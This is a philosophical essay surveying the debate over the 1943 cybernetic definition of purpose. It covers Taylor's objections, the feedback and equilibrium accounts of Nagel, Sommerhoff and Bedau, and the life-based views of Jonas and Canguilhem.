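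The philosopher Alvin Goldman replied in *The compatibility of mechanism and purpose* (1969) that desires do not become unnecessary for behavior just because states of the nervous system are sufficient for it. Similarly, being a square is sufficient for being a rectangle, but having four sides is still necessary, because every square has four sides. If the man could not be in that state of his nervous system without wanting to cross the room, the desire could be necessary even though the state was sufficient to move his legs. Goldman's reply supports what Ducasse had said in 1926, but it does not show how a desire must cause an act for the act to have a purpose.

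The philosopher Ruth Macklin also objected to Taylor's new position that purpose cannot be reduced to causes. On that position, he faces an awkward question that Donald Davidson raised in 1963 about explaining actions by reasons. Suppose the driver knows that turning the key will both start the motor and silence a warning chime, and she wants both. She might still turn it only to start the motor. If her desire to start the motor did not cause her to turn the key, what makes it the desire she acted on? Taylor could answer that it is a basic fact that she acted for that purpose. This answer is consistent, but it gives up the explanation he offered in 1950 and leaves Rosenblueth and Wiener nothing further to look for, in the driver or the torpedo, that would show whether he was right.

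## Can a more careful feedback account escape the objections?

Other philosophers were unwilling to treat purpose as a basic fact. They kept Rosenblueth and Wiener's idea that whether a thing is directed to a goal depends on how it works, and tried to state it in a way that excluded Taylor's clock, brick and weighted wheel. The main ones were R. B. Braithwaite; Gerd Sommerhoff, whose *Analytical Biology* also came out in 1950; and Ernest Nagel, who wrote a chapter on the subject in 1961 and returned to it in lectures in 1977. They usually spoke of goal-directed systems, a term that also covers things without beliefs or desires, such as kidneys.

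### Plasticity and persistence

The biologist E. S. Russell had already listed the outward signs of goal-directed activity. In his list, which appears in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, action normally stops when it reaches the goal and continues if it doesn't. If one method fails, others may take its place, and the goal varies less than the methods used to reach it. Because the list relies on the word "goal", it could not explain what a goal is. Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel wanted to say much the same thing in terms of causes alone.

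They relied on two properties, plasticity and persistence. By Tugby's definitions, a system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if it stays on course for the outcome by compensating for disturbances, within some range. A falcon hunting over a field has both properties, because it reaches its prey from wherever in the field it starts and changes its flight when the prey runs.

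Braithwaite's main idea, plasticity, answers Taylor's example of a brick that falls from a ledge and kills a passer-by. Braithwaite's test is how wide a range of conditions would still lead to the same result. For the brick the range is narrow, because it would have hit the pavement if the man had walked a meter to the left. The test also replaces the troublesome phrase "may be interpreted", since two observers who disagree about what matters would still get the same answer.

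Nagel used persistence against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who explained goal-directed processes by programs, such as the one in an organism's genes. Patrick Suppes, a former student of Nagel's, recounts the argument in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012). Nagel replied that control by a program is not enough, because a program also controls the knee jerk, which isn't persistent. The leg kicks the same way whatever is in front of it. By this standard, the snake's strike, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had called purposeful, isn't goal-directed either, and neither is a single throw of a dart. A defender would have to count the snake or the player over many attempts as the persistent system.

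Sommerhoff defined "correlation", which the 1943 paper had left undefined. His *directive correlation* depends on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Suppose a ship could turn 10 degrees left, hold its course or turn 10 degrees right. A torpedo is directively correlated with the ship if it would make the matching turn in each case and so hit the ship. The clock that stops at midnight on New Year's Eve fails this test. In some years timekeepers have added a second just before midnight, and the clock would not have run one second longer to match.

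Sommerhoff thought of goal-directedness as an objective property that an observer can discover by watching a system over time, without assuming hidden mental states. According to *A Sharper Image* (2020), he also required the results to be highly improbable in advance. This would presumably exclude rivers, since water is expected to run down to the sea. But how improbable a result is depends on what one already takes for granted. A torpedo is quite likely to hit its target, given its wiring. A marble is unlikely to end up at the exact bottom of a bowl if one knows only that it started somewhere inside, but nearly certain to do so once one adds gravity.

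Nagel's version is the most exact. *Teleology* sets it out using a system *S* with parts *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, each in some state, and a state *G* of the whole system. Suppose *S* is in *G*, and one part changes in a way that would by itself take *S* out of *G*. Nagel calls this a *primary variation*. *S* is "directively organized" toward *G* if its parts then change so that *S* stays in *G* or moves back toward it. His example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent. When the animal drinks, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less. When it sweats, they do the opposite. The definition uses no word for an aim and doesn't specify the mechanism.

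### The equilibrium problem

A cup of coffee meets the conditions of plasticity and persistence, yet nobody thinks it is trying to reach room temperature. Coffee loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's, so the difference halves in equal times. If it starts 8 degrees above the room, it will later be 4 degrees above, then 2, then 1. The error of the torpedo that halved it at each correction shrank in the same way. If someone warms the coffee to 6 degrees above the room, the difference falls to 3 and then 1.5, and iced coffee approaches the same temperature from below.

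A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from whichever side it starts. Taylor made this kind of objection in 1950 with a pendulum that, after a gust of wind disturbs it, returns to its lowest point in shrinking swings. His missile on a taut wire also passes both tests. In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the *equilibrium problem*. A definition can't simply exclude all equilibrium systems, meaning those that tend toward a steady state, because the system that regulates water in the blood is one of them and is genuinely goal-directed.

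Nagel agreed that the two properties were not enough. If every process that restores an equilibrium counted as goal-directed, he wrote, the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous". Taylor had said something similar about the 1943 definition.

One could accept the result and say that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Rosenblueth and Wiener, Braithwaite and Nagel all thought that plasticity and persistence do, and *Teleology* asks why a ball in a bowl should not be goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile. After all, the ball returns only while it stays inside the bowl. This is reasonable, but the ranking is hard to state. The coffee reaches room temperature from anywhere between freezing and boiling, in any room, and unlike a torpedo it doesn't depend on a battery. If the degree depends on the range of disturbances, the coffee is more goal-directed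 than most torpedoes.

Bedau adds that anyone who counts all equilibrium systems as goal-directed will get the goals of malfunctioning ones wrong. Such a system may be plastic and persistent about the wrong state, and that state would then count as its goal. For example, the badly wired torpedo that always steers for a point behind the ship would have that point as its goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this consequence, but Nagel wanted an account for biologists, who need to be able to say that a diseased kidney is failing.

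Another proposal is that an equilibrium becomes a goal when people take an interest in it. Bedau objects that there would then have been no goal-directed systems before there were people, and that forms of life nobody ever discovers would have no goals. Interest also doesn't seem to be enough. A man who bets money that the marble will return to the bottom cares where it goes, but his bet does not give the marble a goal.

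### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel kept plasticity and persistence and added Sommerhoff's condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, or "orthogonal". Two variables are independent in this sense if, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment.

A simple pendulum shows what he wanted to exclude. When the bob is a small distance *x* from its lowest point, the force pulling it back is roughly

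*F* = −(*mg*/*L*)*x*,

where *m* is the mass of the bob, *g* the strength of gravity and *L* the length of the string. Once the bob is at a certain distance, the laws of nature determine the force. The distance and the force can't vary separately.

Nagel contrasted this with a steam engine that has a Watt governor. The governor has two weighted arms that spin with the engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which lets less steam into the cylinders. If someone unhitches the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. No law of nature connects the two, and they vary together only because of how somebody built the machine.

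Nagel said only that no *known* law connects them. Suppes reports that Nagel did not mind making the distinction relative to current knowledge, and regards this as an honest admission about the state of science. But it oddly implies that a pendulum would have passed the test before anyone knew the law of the pendulum. In 1961 Nagel had pointed out that people once regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they believed that each thing had a natural place. He thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. If it does not, Taylor's complaint about arbitrary interpretation returns, except that the interpretation now depends on the state of physics rather than on the observer's preferences.

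### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau thinks it is clear enough what independence is, but unclear which variables must be independent. He considers several answers and tests most of them by adding something to a pendulum.

If any two independent variables are enough to meet the condition, some pendulums meet it. The bob could hang from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature of the air. Temperature and gravity are independent, and both affect the swing. Or the pendulum could hang from a balloon, so that gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises and strengthens as it sinks. In the formula above, the rubber band varies *L* and the balloon varies *g*. Both pendulums still return to their lowest point, but neither has a goal. Bedau observes that most real pendulums are like this, because air resistance and the length of the string are always changing a little. The condition excludes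 only ideal pendulums, which are very rare.

In these cases gravity alone restores the bob, whereas kidneys and muscles both help to restore the water in the blood. So the condition might be that a system needs two independent *restoring* forces. Bedau then gives the pendulum a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath. For small swings the force becomes

*F* = −(*mg*/*L*)*x* − *cx*,

where *c* depends on the strength of the magnet. Someone can change the magnet without changing gravity, so the two forces are independent, and both pull the bob back. It is still just a pendulum.

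A defender might require the restoring forces to be coordinated. That would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet do not work together in any interesting way. But it would also exclude Nagel's own standard example, the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood, not to the other.

A feedback account might instead require the forces that disturb a system to be independent of the forces that restore it. This excludes every pendulum discussed so far, but Andrew Woodfield and others saw that it also excludes nearly everything else. A system persists when its restoring forces match the disturbing ones. For example, a mammal whose kidneys worked independently of how much it drank would soon be ill.

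Nagel answered Woodfield by requiring disturbing and restoring forces to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. The engine and governor pass, since the balance disappears when somebody removes the governor. But Bedau points out that the balance between a marble's displacement and the force returning it also disappears if somebody shatters the bowl, since the marble then stays wherever a push leaves it. The bowl has a structure too, though a simple one, and the marble's return depends on that structure as well as on gravity.

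The last condition comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, who suggested that the causal connection between disturbance and restoration must not be too simple or direct. Bedau replies by describing a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, which hangs from another pendulum above an electromagnet in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the temperature of the rubber. These connections are very indirect, but the pendulum does not have a goal, and making them even more indirect would not give it one.

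The shattered bowl does refute Nagel's condition as he worded it, but the wording misses a difference between the bowl and the governor. An engineer can detach the governor's linkage from its own engine's valve and attach it to the valve of a second engine, so that the speed of the first controls the steam in the second. In the governor, one part responds to the error, another makes the correction, and the connection between them is a separate part that can be moved. In the bowl, the slope that the marble has climbed also pushes it back, so the response to the error can't be separated from the correction.

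The contraption has a similar gap. Traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band, but nothing measures how far the bob has swung and uses the measurement to bring it back. Bedau made the causes complicated without arranging them in a feedback loop. He says in a note that analogous conclusions apply to accounts based on internal features such as feedback loops, but his pendulums do not establish that.

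### Can an observer detect feedback from outside?

*Teleology* accepts that requiring negative feedback would exclude pendulums and marbles, and suggests that a feedback loop may be the mechanism that makes Nagel's variables independent. If so, the best repair for the later theories is the idea the cyberneticians started with in 1943. But the cyberneticians also wanted to recognize purpose without examining an object's internal workings.

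William Wimsatt thought that feedback itself had "not yet received the critical attention it deserves". Whether anyone can identify feedback from inputs and outputs alone matters a great deal to the 1943 definition.

The record of a single run does not show whether a system is using feedback. If a torpedo corrects half its error at each step, and a cup of coffee loses half its temperature difference from the room in the same time, both follow the same equation. Where *e* is the present error or difference, the torpedo's next error is *e* − ½*e* and the coffee's next difference is ½*e*. The first expression suggests a device that measures an error and acts on it, and the second suggests a quantity that decays, but the two are equal, so the numbers fit both descriptions equally well.

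Varying the input doesn't always help either. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its signal by 90 and subtracts a tenth of its output from its input. The amplification is then

90 / (1 + 90 × 0.1) = 9.

An amplifier that multiplies by 9 without a feedback loop gives the same output as the feedback amplifier for every input. If both are in closed boxes, nobody can tell them apart by feeding in signals.

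Someone who opens the boxes can tell them apart by tracing the wires, or by weakening the main component in each by half. The plain amplifier's output then falls from 9 times the input to 4.5. The output of the one with feedback falls only from 9 to about 8.2, because less is subtracted from its input when its output is weaker. A behaviorist might heat the closed boxes to try to weaken the components from outside, and see which output held steadier. But an engineer could build a plain amplifier from parts that heat does not affect, and the two would again behave alike.

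A torpedo is easier to investigate than an amplifier because part of its loop runs through the water, where an observer can interrupt or replace the sound and watch the corrections change. This test still does not quite separate the torpedo from the coffee, which stops cooling if someone insulates the cup and follows the temperature of the room if someone changes it. Energy does separate them, because a faint sound can turn a torpedo that weighs more than a ton, while a cup of coffee cools only when heat is removed from it. An observer can measure this difference from outside. It would have been a useful criterion for Rosenblueth and Wiener to keep, but they gave up the energy condition when they admitted passive purposeful behavior.

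The 1943 paper's behavioristic method therefore does not fit well with its definition of teleological behavior. If two boxes can behave alike when only one contains feedback, then feedback isn't a way of behaving, and the paper is defining teleological behavior partly by its mechanism. A strictly behavioral definition can use only properties such as plasticity and persistence, which the coffee also has. Excluding the coffee requires looking inside the system, which means abandoning the behavioristic method.

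### Feedback with a target

Some later defenders accepted that drawback. Thomas Simon returned to the cyberneticians' approach in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976), where he observed that the subject had received little attention for some years. Most philosophers who had dealt with it wanted to replace words such as "goal" and "purpose" with terms that don't suggest an end. Simon named Larry Wright and Charles Taylor (not the Taylor who attacked Wiener) as notable exceptions.

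Roger Faber's account, developed in the 1980s, is reductionist in the same spirit. According to *Teleology*, it requires a goal-directed system to work by negative feedback and to contain a representation of its goal state. The philosopher Frederick Adams had proposed the same two conditions in 1979. In his example, the position of a thermostat's dial represents the temperature. The proposal makes a reference value, under the name "representation", part of the definition of a goal.

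Each condition excludes something that the other allows. The feedback condition excludes the marble, but probably not the Earth's climate. Over hundreds of thousands of years, a warmer climate makes rock weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. When the climate is colder, weathering slows, carbon dioxide from volcanoes builds up, and the planet warms. This is an indirect loop with separate parts, and geologists sometimes call it a thermostat, but it has no purpose in any ordinary sense. Faber's second condition excludes it because nothing in the rock stores a temperature for the planet to reach.

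A representation of the goal also settles what the goal is when the system never reaches it, which plasticity and persistence could not do. It is less clear that a thermostat has such a representation. Woodfield thought that talk of representation in such simple machines was a metaphor borrowed from minds. Douglas Ehring, who described the bird that only wounds its prey, argued that requiring a representation is circular. This seems plausible. The number printed on the dial is there for the owner, and a misprint would not change how the machine works. A certain position of the dial surely stands for 20 degrees because the thermostat then works to bring the room to 20 degrees, but the representation was supposed to explain what it is to work to bring something about.

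Faber might answer that the explanation needs only causes. With the dial in that position, a switch turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. This answer removes the circularity, but "representation" then means very little more than a part whose position determines where the system settles. The curve of a bowl also determines where a marble settles. To exclude the bowl, Faber has to rely on his other condition, that the part must operate within a feedback loop.

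Arthur Falk, in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, also defended the view that negative feedback explains what purposiveness is. He replied to one of Richard Taylor's arguments by developing a theory of natural signs, and he used evolution to explain how feedback systems could arise without a designer. He did not think that evolution has a purpose or works by negative feedback. He thought an evolutionary account of purpose leaves people dissatisfied because it can never quite remove the element of luck.

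### Is value what is missing?

Bedau drew a different lesson from the failed repairs. He thought marbles and pendulums lack purpose because their behavior does no good to anything, not because it involves too few variables or causes that are too direct. A woodpecker's hunt for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble can roll to the bottom of a bowl without benefiting anyone or anything.

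To test this, he imagines two cases in which the marble's behavior provides a benefit. In one, a creature's organ of balance is something like a marble in a bowl, and the creature stays upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In the other, people put a bowl with a marble in it on a surface to find out how steady the surface is. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but now it has a function and belongs to something that has goals.

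A critic may say that the creature makes the difference because it is complicated, not because it benefits. Bedau answers that complexity alone is not enough. A solar system with many planets, rings and moons can contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

By "good for" Bedau means more than "tends to keep in existence". Water is good for a plant because the plant has its own interests in surviving and flourishing, whatever anyone else thinks. A steady flow of water also sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which can't be better or worse off. Bedau offers value only as a necessary condition, and he loosens that condition in a note. The behavior need not actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be.

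Nagel's successors can reply that the solar system is the wrong comparison because, though complicated, it contains no feedback. In Bedau's creature, the marble's position presumably affects which muscles tighten, and they change how the creature leans, which moves the marble. By turning the marble into an organ, Bedau both gave it a beneficiary and put it in a feedback loop, so his example does not show which change introduced the goal.

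To separate them, one needs a feedback system that does nobody any good. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon that kills innocent people comes close. Suppose its designer meant it to hunt tanks, but it hunts villagers instead. Their deaths benefit nobody, and nobody intended or believed that they would benefit anyone. Bedau's condition then implies that the weapon is not directed to killing them. That is hard to believe if the weapon follows a villager who dodges behind a wall. Bedau could insist that the weapon only behaves as if it had that goal, but he would need a reason other than the condition itself.

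There are also conditions on how a system works that Bedau did not consider. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium *attractor*. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, toward which a system moves from many starting points. A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a continuing supply of energy to keep going, as an animal does. Coffee at room temperature and a marble at the bottom of a bowl need no such supply, so this condition excludes both, along with every ordinary pendulum.

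This condition may draw the line in the wrong place, however. The candle flame that Perry took care to exclude needs a supply of energy, so it looks like a far-from-equilibrium attractor, as does the whirlpool. Conversely, *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) objects that the condition excludes the creatures of Lenia, a simulated world in which patterns move about and recover from disturbance. These creatures meet many of the traditional criteria for goal-directedness, but Lenia has no explicit variable for energy. The paper suggests instead ranking systems on a single scale by how complex their attractors are, with the ball in the bowl at the low end, but it leaves open whether that can work.

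A defender can also accept Bedau's diagnosis and try to explain value by how a system works. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes this approach to living things. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or fall apart, so some of the courses it could take preserve it and others lead to its breakdown. On this view, goal-directedness is a bias toward the courses that preserve the system. Water is good for the plant because the plant's organization depends on it, and an observer can discover this without first deciding what is valuable. The marble does not depend on reaching the bottom of the bowl in this way, since it would still be a marble on the floor.

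Bedau would ask why the whirlpool does not also have interests, since it too lasts only as long as the water keeps coming. *Teleology* describes accounts of biological organization that offer one answer. They require a system to have different parts that play different roles in maintaining one another, and a whirlpool does not qualify because it is water throughout. Bedau could say that this is one more condition about complexity, like those he tested on the pendulum. But the condition is not arbitrary, because parts that maintain one another give the system something to lose when one of them fails.

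The reply works better for Nagel's example of the kidneys than for the machines that started the dispute. The cat chasing the mouse will starve if it never catches anything, so its chase helps to maintain the cat. The homing torpedo, however, maintains nothing by reaching the ship, where it explodes.

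## Which side did later philosophers think had the better of it?

Most later philosophers who wrote about the 1943 definition agreed with Taylor that it fails, but they agreed much less about what purpose is. Some thought, as Taylor did in 1950, that purpose requires an agent with desires and beliefs. Others thought it begins with life, so that even an amoeba has purposes although it believes nothing.

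The first replies did not divide neatly between the two sides either. Adrian Moulyn (1951) wrote to *Philosophy of Science* that its recent discussion had overlooked "the psychological side of the problem". This criticism is fair to Rosenblueth and Wiener, who wanted to recognize purpose from the act alone, but less fair to Taylor, whose rejoinder had just explained purpose by what an agent wants and believes.

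J. O. Wisdom (1951), in *The Hypothesis of Cybernetics*, distinguished the claim that negative feedback is the chief mechanism of the central nervous system from the claim that this mechanism explains purposive and adaptive behavior. Wisdom called the hypothesis striking and fundamentally important, and found support for it in resemblances between organisms and electronic machines. Nahas nevertheless lists Wisdom among the critics of cybernetics. Wisdom's praise is compatible with that label, because such resemblances are evidence about how the nervous system works and can't show that a missile on a taut wire has a purpose. Someone could therefore accept everything the cyberneticians said about the cerebellum and still agree with Taylor about what "purpose" means.

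Nahas's list of critics also includes Churchman and Ackoff, whose *Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics* appeared in *Social Forces* in 1950, and the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. According to Nahas, Taylor and von Bertalanffy both objected that the theory makes purposive things too passive. If a goal must be something in the surroundings that sends out signals, an animal can only react to it. But a hungry fox sets out across an empty field before it has received any signal from a rabbit. This is a good objection to the 1943 wording. It is weaker against later control theorists such as Powers, who put the target inside the system, because the fox's hunger can then start the search.

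### Was the definition too broad?

Taylor's complaint that the definition covers things without a purpose has held up well. Nahas repeats the examples of the weighted roulette wheel and the clock that stops at New Year, and agrees that the definition has odd consequences. Nagel and Bedau worked on the same difficulty, using pendulums and marbles as examples.

Rózsahegyi offers the best defense of the definition on this point. She imagines a wall clock that has stopped at eleven. The position of its hands is a final condition, but it plays no part in explaining how the clock ran before it stopped. On her reading, Rosenblueth and Wiener counted a final condition as a goal only if it belongs to the thing's own organization, so that nobody can explain the earlier behavior without mentioning it. Explaining why a torpedo turned left requires mentioning the ship on its left, but we can explain why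 a clock ticked without mentioning the time at which it later stopped.

This answers the clock and brick examples without appealing to what an observer finds interesting. But the 1943 definition does not contain the condition, and the behavioristic method was supposed to leave out "organization". The condition also lets in the compass needle, because explaining why the needle swings requires mentioning the direction in which it comes to rest. Rosenblueth and Wiener had accepted the compass by then, so they might not have objected.

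### Must the goal be something in the surroundings?

Later philosophers also supported the objection about missing goals, Scheffler most fully. Nahas reports that Taylor's point covered goals that do not exist yet as well as goals that never will, and gives the adult form of an organism as an example. A tadpole grows toward being a frog without receiving signals from a frog. This case is worse for the 1943 paper than the search for the Grail, because the paper defines a goal as a correlation with *another* object or event, and being a frog is a condition of the animal itself.

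Von Glasersfeld's answer, that past experience guides people to their lost keys, does not explain how a tadpole develops into a frog, since the tadpole has never been one. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if a program directs it, and that an organism's genes contain such a program. His answer does cover the tadpole because, on his account, the cause of the adult form is already present in the tadpole's genes.

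Nahas objects that a program is an artifact. People write programs to do things they want done, so explaining an organism's purposes by a genetic program relies on the programmer's purpose. Mayr could reply that "program" just means a chemical sequence with certain effects. But then calling the sequence a program doesn't explain why those effects are goals, any more than the curve of a bowl explains why the bottom should be the goal of a marble rolling in it.

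Mayr did not fully side with the cyberneticians either. He thought that the naval officer who fires a torpedo, not the torpedo itself, determines its target. Later critics of the feedback definition pressed this objection hardest, arguing that a machine's purpose belongs to somebody else.

### Serving a purpose and having one

A knife is for cutting because people make and use it to cut. Philosophers call such a purpose *extrinsic*, because it comes from outside the thing. A purpose is *intrinsic* if it belongs to the thing itself, as the search for food belongs to the fox. Immanuel Kant gave the distinction its best-known modern form in 1790. He granted that organisms and artifacts both look designed, but organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and each of their parts is both a means to the others and an end that the others serve.

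The 1943 paper had used the word "intrinsically" for torpedoes, and some of the cyberneticians' American predecessors would have objected. According to Nahas, Howard Warren had compared purposive behavior to the governor of an engine, but in 1916 he held that self-regulating systems have only the purposes people give them. Perry quoted and agreed with William James's remark that the mind "not only serves a final purpose, but brings a final purpose". He thought that the better scientists understood the organism, the more they would find this ability in it, without needing a separate mind.

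Hans Jonas developed the distinction into a full argument against cybernetics, which he published in 1953 and revised for *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). As Sachs (2022) explains in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas accepted that engineers could use the concepts of feedback and signals, but he objected to the further claim that these concepts explain, in the same literal sense, what missiles, animals and thinkers do.

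Jonas asks us to imagine a person steering a torpedo toward its target. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is only his instrument. An engineer then replaces the pilot with a regulator that connects sensors to the rudder. Jonas denies that the regulator has a purpose, because it is a mechanical part like the others. He also denies that the torpedo as a whole has acquired one, because it had none with the pilot aboard and it would be strange if removing him gave it one. Any purpose the torpedo serves therefore still belongs to people.

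Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of the car had used nearly the same substitution to argue the opposite, so the substitution alone can't settle the matter. A cybernetician could say that the regulator takes over the pilot's purpose along with his job, much as an artificial heart valve takes over the work of the natural one.

Jonas's reply to this, as Nahas sets it out, is that the pilot's purpose lies in his reason for holding the course, not in the loop between his eyes and his hands. A description of what he sees and how he steers omits that reason. The loop would be the same whether he was flying medicine to a hospital or smuggling whisky. One can ignore his reasons only if he is merely following orders, like a robot, and then the purpose of whoever gave the orders needs explaining. Jonas thought this chain of purposes ends in what he called "ultimate concerns", the ends people live by.

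A control theorist could add higher-level feedback loops. In Powers's scheme, a system that compares the hospital's supplies with what it needs could set the pilot's course, and a still higher system could set that system's target. Jonas would ask why it should matter to any of these systems whether its error shrinks. Adding a higher system gives the lower one a new target, but it does not make anything matter to either.

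### Why Jonas thought purpose begins with life

Jonas thought that things matter to an organism because it has to keep working to exist. It survives by taking in food and air and constantly rebuilding itself from them. "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal", he wrote in 1968. A shrew that cannot feed for a day will probably die and soon decay, whereas a torpedo can lie in a rack for ten years and still be a torpedo.

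This gives Jonas an answer to the problem of failure. Jonas pointed out that the patient with purpose tremor counts as failing because he wanted to drink, whereas the overcorrecting machine only swings more and more widely. By the same reasoning, nothing inside the badly wired torpedo could show that passing behind the ship was a mistake, because hitting or missing the ship is neither good nor bad for the torpedo.

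Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who had also trained in medicine, made a related point about illness. If health were just the statistical average, being ill would only mean being unusual, as a very tall man is. Canguilhem held that medicine exists because people feel sick, not because doctors tell them they are. He thought an organism's environment is never neutral to it. A thermostat, by contrast, is no better or worse off whether or not the room is at 20 degrees. He saw health as the ability to adapt by establishing new norms when conditions change.

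His student Gilbert Simondon added that organisms keep some conditions steady as a means to development, and sometimes have to give up one steady state for another. A feverish body, for example, maintains a temperature of 39 degrees as actively as it maintained 37 the week before. Simondon thought the cyberneticians had mistaken the means for the end. Powers could describe the fever as a higher system resetting a lower one, so the example doesn't refute control theory itself, but it does count against the idea that purpose is only a matter of holding something steady.

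An obvious objection to Jonas is that many purposive acts do nothing for survival. If any animal acts for a purpose, a female octopus guarding her eggs does, yet she stops eating and dies at about the time they hatch. Jonas's account can answer this objection if it treats the struggle to stay alive as a condition of having purposes, not as the aim of every act. Nahas reads Jonas this way. On this reading, having a life to lose is enough for the octopus to have ends of her own.

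### Where Jonas and Taylor part

Jonas and Taylor agree that one can't infer purpose from a thing's movements, and that people attribute their own purposes to missiles. Nahas finds Jonas and the French critics broadly in line with Taylor's criticisms, but thinks they explain the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose better than Taylor did. Taylor said that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate process without referring to human purposes, and Jonas tried to explain what kind of thing can have purposes.

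Taylor and Jonas would disagree about particular cases, however. An oak sending its roots toward water has a purpose on Jonas's view, because its life depends on the water. It has none on Taylor's 1950 account, unless we extend the word "belief" to oaks. The hospital cart that stores a map and a destination is a harder case for Taylor, who would have to explain why the map is not a belief, than for Jonas, who could point out that the cart needs nothing.

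Jonas also held that science alone could not reveal purpose in nature. He imagined an observer without a body who knew all of physics and could follow every atom passing through a fox. Jonas thought this observer would see only a temporary pattern of atoms, not a fox. "Life can be known only by life", he wrote. He thought we can recognize living things because we are alive ourselves and know from the inside what it is to need something.

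Sachs accepts Jonas's case against cybernetics but not this further claim. He agrees that feedback between an animal and its surroundings is not enough for purpose, but he thinks recent theoretical biology has found a better kind of causal circle, in which an organism's parts maintain one another. For example, the heart pushes blood through the arteries, and the arteries bring the heart muscle the oxygen it needs to keep beating. The whole system also takes in energy and matter from outside. Sachs thinks these two features together explain how an organism can be distinct from its surroundings and yet depend on them, which Jonas thought no mechanism could explain.

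A torpedo's parts do not keep one another going in this way. Its microphones steer the rudder, but the rudder does nothing to maintain the microphones. Sachs thus rejects the cyberneticians' definition but, like them, looks for a scientific account of purpose that relies on circular causes and doesn't require beliefs or desires. He would have to revise his account if biologists found an obviously purposive animal whose parts did not maintain one another, whereas Jonas's appeal to what we know from inside does not depend on any such finding.

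### Who defended the cyberneticians?

The 1943 essay kept its reputation while its definition was losing support, so its reputation is a poor guide to whether philosophers agreed with it. Citations are no better. Campbell and Rosenberg cited the 1950 reply in *Action, Purpose, and Consciousness Among the Computers* (1973), but by then philosophers had a new kind of machine to discuss.

Von Glasersfeld names Taylor and clearly defends Wiener and his colleagues. He traces the dispute to the claim that they did not need to speak of purpose, because ordinary causes could explain everything they described. In his view, this claim confuses two ideas that people have called teleology. One is the belief that future events bring themselves about, which science rightly rejects. The other is goal-directed behavior, which experimenters can demonstrate. He borrows an example from Gerd Sommerhoff, in which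 a rat that has learned to find food in a maze swims to the food when someone floods the maze. Swimming takes quite different muscle movements, so the rat must have learned where to go rather than a series of steps.

The rat is good evidence that goal-directed behavior is real, but Taylor never denied that. Von Glasersfeld's summary fits one part of Taylor's argument, the remark that Stevenson Smith had described self-correcting machines without mentioning purpose, but it omits Taylor's charge that feedback and purpose are different things. Taylor and von Glasersfeld agreed that a purpose is not a future event acting on the present. Von Glasersfeld quotes a 1967 encyclopedia article in which Taylor blames the rejection of final causes partly on "a widespread misconception" of what a purpose is.

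Rózsahegyi, who also names Taylor, agrees partly with each side. She accepts the critics' point that nobody can fully explain a machine's goal without referring to the people who built it. But she thinks referring to them is not enough, because the same point applies to a hunting rifle. The rifle works the same way whether or not there is a deer in front of it, whereas a homing torpedo's whole operation changes when a ship comes within range. Saying only that both weapons serve human purposes misses this difference, and Rózsahegyi considers it quite legitimate for the cyberneticians to look for a concept that captures it.

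Her verdict seems right about machines. It also shows how much of the dispute concerned two different questions. Taylor asked whose purpose the torpedo's behavior serves, while Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what distinguishes that behavior from a rifle's. Saying that the torpedo serves the crew's purpose answers Taylor's question well but doesn't address theirs.

Powers defended a modified version of the control-based theory of purpose he had inherited. In the late 1970s, he recalled that a cybernetic revolution in psychology had once seemed just about to start, and said it was "still just about to start". He compared the movement to a river that enters a desert, divides into a hundred channels and sinks into the sand. He blamed a series of blunders, including the misreading of Wiener's diagram.

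Researchers have kept looking for an account of purpose that doesn't require a mind, but neither *A Matter of Time* nor *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, both from 2026, returns to the 1943 definition.

### How did Taylor's own account fare?

Taylor's rejoinder had explained purpose by a belief and a desire that together cause an act. Donald Davidson argued for a version of this idea as an account of human action in 1963, and it became the standard view among English-speaking philosophers of action. Taylor himself had given it up by 1966.

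As an account of purpose in general it had serious rivals. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor held that behavior is directed to a goal when it happens because the goal requires it. A bird with a hungry brood flies off to find worms because feeding the brood requires worms. Larry Wright proposed in *Teleological Explanations* (1976) that a creature does *B* for the sake of *G* if these conditions hold:

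1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The second condition is close to Perry's requirement that the result must make a difference to whether the response occurs. Neither formula mentions a belief or a desire, so a philosopher who accepted either one could think the 1943 definition hopeless and still disagree with Richard Taylor about what a purpose is.

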